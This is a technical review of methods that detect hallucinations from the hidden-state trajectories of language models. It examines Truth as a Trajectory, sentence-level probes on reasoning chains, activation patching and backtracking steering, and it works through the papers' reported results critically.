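A model's hidden states form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A path across layers goes up one column and shows how the model arrives at its prediction of the next token. A path across tokens goes along one row and shows how the states at that layer differ as the answer grows. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses both, defining a token's trajectory as its states from the first layer to the last and also treating a whole generation as the sequence of final-layer states. A path across both layers and tokens goes up the first column, then the second, and so on until it has covered the grid.

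Steps between layers and steps between tokens mean different things. From one layer to the next, a token's state changes by exactly what the attention and feed-forward blocks added to it. The model does not produce the next token's state by adding to the current one's, so the difference between them at the same layer is only a comparison of two tokens, and part of it simply reflects that they are different words.

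### Displacement, velocity and curvature

Let h(t, ℓ) be the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ. Damirchi and colleagues define three basic measures of a path across layers:

displacement: d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

velocity: v(t, ℓ) = ‖d(t, ℓ)‖

curvature: κ(t, ℓ) = d(t, ℓ) · d(t, ℓ−1) / (‖d(t, ℓ)‖ × ‖d(t, ℓ−1)‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Curvature is the cosine of the angle between two successive displacements. For a path across tokens, researchers instead subtract the states of neighbouring tokens at one layer.

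Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a token's state moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (7, 7). The displacements are (3, 4) and (4, 3), so the velocity is 5 both times. The curvature is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the path is almost straight. If the next displacement were (−4, −3), the path would reverse direction and the curvature would be −1.

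The name is confusing because a straight path has the highest "curvature". Damirchi and colleagues describe higher values as more abrupt changes of direction, the reverse of what their formula gives. Anyone reusing the measure should check which convention a paper follows.

Zero is also a misleading baseline for paths across tokens. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, a preprint by a single researcher at a company, analysed more than 25,000 reasoning texts by two Llama models. The average cosine between successive steps at the final layer was about −0.4 in law, science, code and mathematics, and Anderson interprets this as a universal zigzag in how models reason. However, completely unrelated points would give about −0.5. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent, centred on zero and have an average squared length of V, then:

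average of (x₂ − x₁) · (x₃ − x₂) = −V

average squared length of each step = 2V

The ratio is −0.5 because the middle point is added in the first step and subtracted in the second. A value of −0.4 may therefore mean only that neighbouring tokens have largely unrelated states at the final layer.

### How Truth as a Trajectory works

Damirchi and colleagues first looked for simple rules about velocity, curvature and similar measures that would separate correct answers from incorrect ones on four benchmarks. They used the correct answers to find the rules, which should have made the task easier, but no rule worked consistently. Velocity did best in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Qwen2.5 14B were even less consistent. The rules probably failed partly because velocity is a single number that omits the direction of the change.

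Their main method, Truth as a Trajectory (TaT), keeps the direction:

1. Place one candidate answer after the question and run the model on the combined text.
2. Record the hidden state of every token at every layer, and calculate the displacements.
3. Put the displacements in one sequence, with all the layers of the first token, then all the layers of the second, and so on.
4. Pass the sequence through an LSTM, a small recurrent network that updates a running memory at each step.
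5. Convert the memory after the last step into a probability that the candidate is correct.

Training adjusts only the LSTM, which has 4.76 million parameters, or 0.06% as many as Llama 3.1 8B. The argument for using displacements is that subtraction removes much of what stays constant from layer to layer, such as the word's identity, and leaves what the model changed. A classifier trained on the states themselves could learn the vocabulary of one dataset and then fail on another.

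To test this, Damirchi and colleagues used nine question sets. They trained a classifier on each of eight sets and applied it to all the others without further training. The table shows average accuracy on the eight unseen sets, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B, with one column for each training set. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy contain school science questions, and OpenBookQA gives a fact with each question.

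| Input to the classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacements, all tokens and layers (TaT) | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Hidden states, all tokens and layers | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Displacements in no particular order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Last token only, all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Middle layer only, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| One hidden state (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |

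For all eight training sets, TaT had a higher average than the linear probe on unseen sets. The advantage disappeared when TaT used only one layer. When it used only the last token, TaT lost most of the advantage for ARC-Challenge but almost none for ARC-Easy, so it is unclear how much the path across tokens contributes.

### How far the comparisons support the method

The linear probe is a weak baseline. It used one hidden state, from the candidate's last token at the middle layer, while the LSTM used the whole grid of hidden states and could learn more complex patterns. Either advantage could explain the gap of almost nine points after training on ARC-Challenge. A better choice of layer wouldn't have helped the probe much. The best of the last 16 layers averaged 71.9% across all nine sets, compared with 79.6% for TaT.

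A fairer comparison is with the network that used the same displacements in no particular order, which TaT beat by 3.6 to 6.1 points on unseen sets. This is the paper's best evidence that the path itself matters.

The evidence for using displacements instead of hidden states is weaker. An LSTM that processed the hidden states directly did four points better than TaT when both were trained on ARC-Challenge. The two were level when trained on ARC-Easy, and TaT did seven points better when trained on OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect toxic text and tested them on ToxiGen, which contains hateful statements without obvious slurs. Displacements did 0.4 to 2.2 points better than hidden states with three of four models and 1.2 points worse with the fourth. Using displacements may help when the question format changes, but most of TaT's lead over the probe does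 not depend on it.

The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which looks odd because the classifier trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Training on the same kind of question normally helps, and the paper doesn't explain why it would hurt by 12 points. Without BoolQ, the average for the classifier trained on ARC-Challenge falls from 79.3% to 76.8% and the probe's rises from 70.5% to 72.6%, so the headline gap between them shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2. Until someone explains the BoolQ score, the smaller gap is the safer estimate.

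Transfer in the other direction was poor. After training on BoolQ, TaT averaged 53.0% on the other sets, slightly above the probe's 50.6%. Where TaT scored below the probe, the gap was sometimes large, although Damirchi and colleagues describe these cases as marginal. After training on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, TaT scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA and the probe scored 72.2%.

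Damirchi and colleagues claim in their preprint that TaT uncovers "geometric invariants" of valid reasoning. They instead write "structural patterns" in the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a language-processing conference. The softer wording fits the results better, since a true invariant should not depend so much on the training set.

### From a supplied answer to a written one

In all these tests, the model processed candidates from the benchmark instead of writing its own, and each candidate had one label. Damirchi and colleagues note that extending the method to reasoning that models generate themselves would need new tasks, labels and evaluation methods.

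Using a single label for the whole answer is a serious problem when answers are long. An answer of 300 tokens from a model with 32 layers gives 9,600 displacements. If that answer makes 30 claims, three of them false, and its only label is "incorrect", the training data do not show which three are false. The LSTM's memory after the last step must also retain evidence of an error that may have occurred thousands of steps earlier. Even if training succeeded, the method would give only one verdict on the whole answer, which would penalise longer answers and wouldn't show readers which claims to doubt.

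The data also take up a lot of space. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so the path of one such answer contains about 39 million, or roughly 79 megabytes at two bytes each. Ten thousand answers would need almost 800 gigabytes. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reduces the amount of data by summarising the states across tokens, using peak values, quantiles and differences between layers, and then compressing the summaries. Detection then needs fewer resources, but the method gives one score per response, and summarising across tokens discards the position of an error.

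No single position in a biography holds the answer, and even in short answers, hallucination detection depends on the position from which the internal state is taken. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) improved detection by using the state at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token, because models often answer early and then elaborate.

A long answer also has no single correct path for a classifier to learn. *Hallucination Basins* distinguishes questions with one valid answer from tasks such as summarisation, which have unlimited valid answers. A good account of Marie Curie could begin with her birth or with her prizes, and the two versions would produce very different sequences of states. A classifier for long answers would have to learn local signs of a false claim, whatever path the answer takes.

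### Giving each claim its own score

To extend TaT to long answers, researchers would first need labels tied to particular tokens. One simple design keeps the LSTM but takes a score from it at the end of each claim instead of once at the end of the answer. If e is the last token of claim j, and z(e) is the LSTM's memory after it has processed every layer of that token, then:

probability that claim j is false = σ(w · z(e) + b)

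Training would compare this probability with the claim's own label. An answer with 30 claims would then provide 30 labels instead of one. If the probabilities were well calibrated, one minus their average would also estimate the answer's factual precision.

Matching claims to tokens is difficult because a splitter rewrites claims and several claims can share words. In "She shared the 1903 physics Nobel with her husband and Becquerel", the claim about the year is not complete until "Nobel". The hidden state for "1903" can't contain information from later words, so the software should wait until the model has written every word the claim depends on.

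Suitable data exist, but the share of hallucinated text varies widely. *External Observers May See More Clearly* uses sets of answers in which labels mark the first token and the remaining tokens of each hallucinated stretch. The test set of answers by a Mistral model contains only 57 hallucinated stretches, and a detector that marked every token as safe would label about 94% of tokens correctly. In the answers by TinyLlama, a much smaller model, 59% of the tokens were hallucinated. If a detector caught 40 of the 57 stretches, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 82%, so a test of a new method would need far more examples.

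Any such test should also include a classifier that uses only the text, since errors may correlate with certain words or kinds of question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison on logic questions, with a model that passes each text through the same layers several times. Among answers that had not stated a conclusion after 48 tokens, hidden states predicted the correctness of the eventual conclusion with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Comparing 0.76 only with the 0.5 expected from guessing would overstate how much the hidden states added.

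The classifier may also need to treat different kinds of claim differently. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that signs of truth in reasoning texts are mixed up with the type of step, such as making a plan or recalling a fact, so one linear probe for all steps is not ideal. In a long answer, the signs of truth could similarly differ between a date and a statement about causes.

### Scoring a reasoning text one sentence at a time

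Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before their final answer, and some detectors already score these steps separately. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design above. Its dataset contains more than 10,000 chains with over 200,000 steps, counting each sentence as a step. Claude 4.5 gave each sentence two labels, one for whether the sentence itself introduced something incorrect or unsupported, and one for whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong.

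The probe for the first label used a weighted average of the hidden states within the sentence. The last token had about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens carry more information about the whole sentence. Averaging every state since the start of the chain worked less well, because each new sentence changes that average less than the one before. The probe for the second label used the same weighted average together with the sentence's own score. The table shows the AUC for three models. ICR is an earlier detector based on how each layer updates the hidden states.

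| What the detector scores | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| The reasoning so far, at every sentence | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The reasoning so far, at the last sentence | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| The same with ICR, at the last sentence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

ICR does little better than guessing on the first two models, so changes across layers are not necessarily a better signal than the internal states themselves. Lu and colleagues' own probes used ordinary states from one layer.

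The score for each sentence is more useful than the running score for finding where a chain goes wrong. The running score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct sentences, so a high value could reflect a mistake the model had already fixed. But when a fixed cut-off was applied to the sentence scores, the probe caught about a third of the errors in the first part of a chain and over 80% in the last part, partly because early errors were rarer and left weaker signs. Missing an early error is serious in a proof or calculation because later steps build on it.

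These figures may be somewhat too high. The labelling took into account whether the final answer was correct, so an ambiguous sentence in a failed chain may have been more likely to get a bad label. A sentence is also too large a unit for many factual answers, since it can contain four or five claims. The running score makes less sense for biographies, where Zhao and colleagues found that one error rarely leads to others.

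Reasoning text can also hide signs of an error in the final answer. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA with and without the preceding reasoning, and found that including it sometimes made hallucination detection worse. They suggest that a detector can pick up the style of the reasoning instead of evidence about the answer.

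To address this, they test how easily the answer changes. At the end of the reasoning, they add a little random noise to the hidden state at the second-to-last layer and let the model write its answer again. This step is needed only in training, where they repeat it six times per question. They then train a small network to transform the states so that answers that agree with the original lie close together and those that disagree lie far apart. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUC of a supervised probe from 0.79 to 0.84 and that of an unsupervised method from 0.67 to 0.87.

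The method gives one label to one final answer. For a long answer, researchers could add the noise just before each claim, much as Obeso and colleagues restarted generation before each detail to measure semantic entropy. But a correct sentence can continue in many ways, so they would have to check whether the new continuation contradicts the original or just mentions something else.

### Measures that need no training

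A fixed formula would avoid the cost of labels, and several researchers have proposed one for text that models write themselves. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combine both directions of the grid. For each token, they measure how far its state at each layer lies from the previous token's state, and give more weight to the layers at which the token's own state is changing most:

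weight(t, ℓ) = e^(change from the layer below) / sum of the same quantity over all layers

score = average over tokens of [sum over layers of weight(t, ℓ) × change from the previous token]

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this score separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.74 for Qwen3 8B. Treating solutions with fewer tokens as more likely to be correct gave 0.70. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, the score gave 0.56 and the token count 0.79. The score still worked for Qwen3 4B among solutions of similar length, so it measures more than length. But it is not clearly better than counting tokens, which requires no access to the model.

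Average velocity across layers did even worse, with an AUC on the same problems that ranged from 0.59 for Qwen3 1.7B to 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. A value below 0.5 means the states changed less in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, so the direction of the effect depends on the model. This agrees with what Damirchi and colleagues found for supplied answers.

Furuya and Tanimura's score seems to track how much reasoning a model does, which isn't the same as whether its answer is right. When they trained Qwen3 4B on worked solutions, its accuracy rose slightly while the score fell. The difference in score between correct and incorrect answers was also much smaller in subjects such as history and law than in mathematics and physics. Long factual answers mostly depend on recall, so the score would probably be of little use for them.

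Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, trace a path through a conversation using one hidden state per turn. They calculated the cosine between successive changes in this state during tasks such as managing airline bookings. The cosine was lower on average in failed conversations than in successful ones for all six combinations of task and model they compared, but only by 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Failed conversations were also longer, which can distort such measures, so they aligned the conversations turn by turn. Using the path to decide when a model should reason longer raised its success rate on one benchmark from 24.1% to 39.6% and lowered the number of tokens by 11.2%. However, the method can't show which claim in a reply is false, because it uses only one state per turn.

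In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) looked at individual words for objects in image captions written by three models. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and added up the probabilities of the tokens that ranked highest at the final layer. This total rose at an earlier layer for objects that were in the picture than for objects the model had made up.

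This measure follows one word through the layers in text the model wrote itself, so it could in principle be applied to each claim. But it tests whether the text is faithful to a picture, and it may miss false claims about the world, because a model that has thoroughly learned a myth could settle on the false words as early as on true ones.

### Finding out what causes an error

A classifier can detect an error from states that had no part in producing it. Suppose a model writes that Curie was the first woman to teach at Oxford. The states for the words after "Oxford" may differ from those in a correct answer only because the false word is now part of the text. To find out whether a state caused the error, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model still makes the error.

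Researchers can use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In this example, they could run the model on the text up to "the first woman to teach at", then run it again with a passage about Curie's post at the University of Paris placed before the same text. They would copy the state at one token and layer from the second run into the first and let the model continue. If it now wrote "the University of Paris", the state at that position would be part of the cause of the error. Repeating this for each token and layer would show where the error arose.

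Damirchi and colleagues suggest combining patching with TaT and measuring how much each change affects the classifier's score. That measurement alone would show only which states the classifier relies on. Researchers would also have to check whether the text changes, because a patch could lower the score and leave the false claim in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching in states from a reasoning chain led to the correct answer even though the chain had ended in a wrong one. If that also happens in long factual answers, some errors could be corrected using what the model has already computed.

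*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) studied refusal, flattery and writing style, which are spread over many tokens of a response. The researchers began with pairs of contrasting long responses, such as one in verse and one in prose, and measured how much each component of the model contributed to the difference. Steering a small set of attention heads chosen this way worked better than steering heads chosen with probes. This result supports testing causes directly instead of relying on the components that best predict a property. It does not show that the method works for truth, since a wrong date may occupy only two or three tokens.

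### Why a valid path can belong to an uninformative answer

All these truth detectors use labels that mark what is right or wrong in the text, so a path classifier, like a probe on single tokens, does not learn to detect omissions. A method that predicted informativeness would need different labels, such as the share of facts from an independent list that each answer covers.

Informativeness can fall when software acts on a truth signal during generation. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the outputs of attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat and kept the 24 best. After each new token, their software averages the probes' estimates of the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software deletes the last ten tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering, at a strength proportional to the average. The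 steering then continues for the rest of the answer.

The table gives their TruthfulQA results in percent, as judged by two trained models. The last column applies the limits that follow from the two separate shares.

| Method | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.3–66.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 94.5 | 80.6 | 75.0–80.6 |
| Steering with backtracking | 93.9 | 85.8 | 79.7–85.8 |

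Backtracking raised the share of true answers by 27 points but lowered the share of informative ones by almost 14. The share of answers that were both true and informative still rose by at least 12.9 points. Backtracking's lead over Inference-Time Intervention is less certain, because the two methods' ranges overlap slightly.

Without going back, the product of the two percentages fell from 80.6% to 62.1%, below the 66.5% for no steering. Once a model has written the first words of a false statement, steering the words that follow comes too late. Varying the steering strength with p did not help the written answers, for which a fixed strength gave 82.1%.

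TruthfulQA's answers are short, so ten tokens can cover much of an answer. In a long answer, the software would run its check hundreds of times. If it gave false alarms on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, a 300-token answer would have a 95% chance of at least one. A false alarm near the beginning would leave the model steered for nearly the whole answer, and Braun and colleagues found that strong steering can make models invent facts. A version for long answers would have to switch the steering off after each corrected claim.
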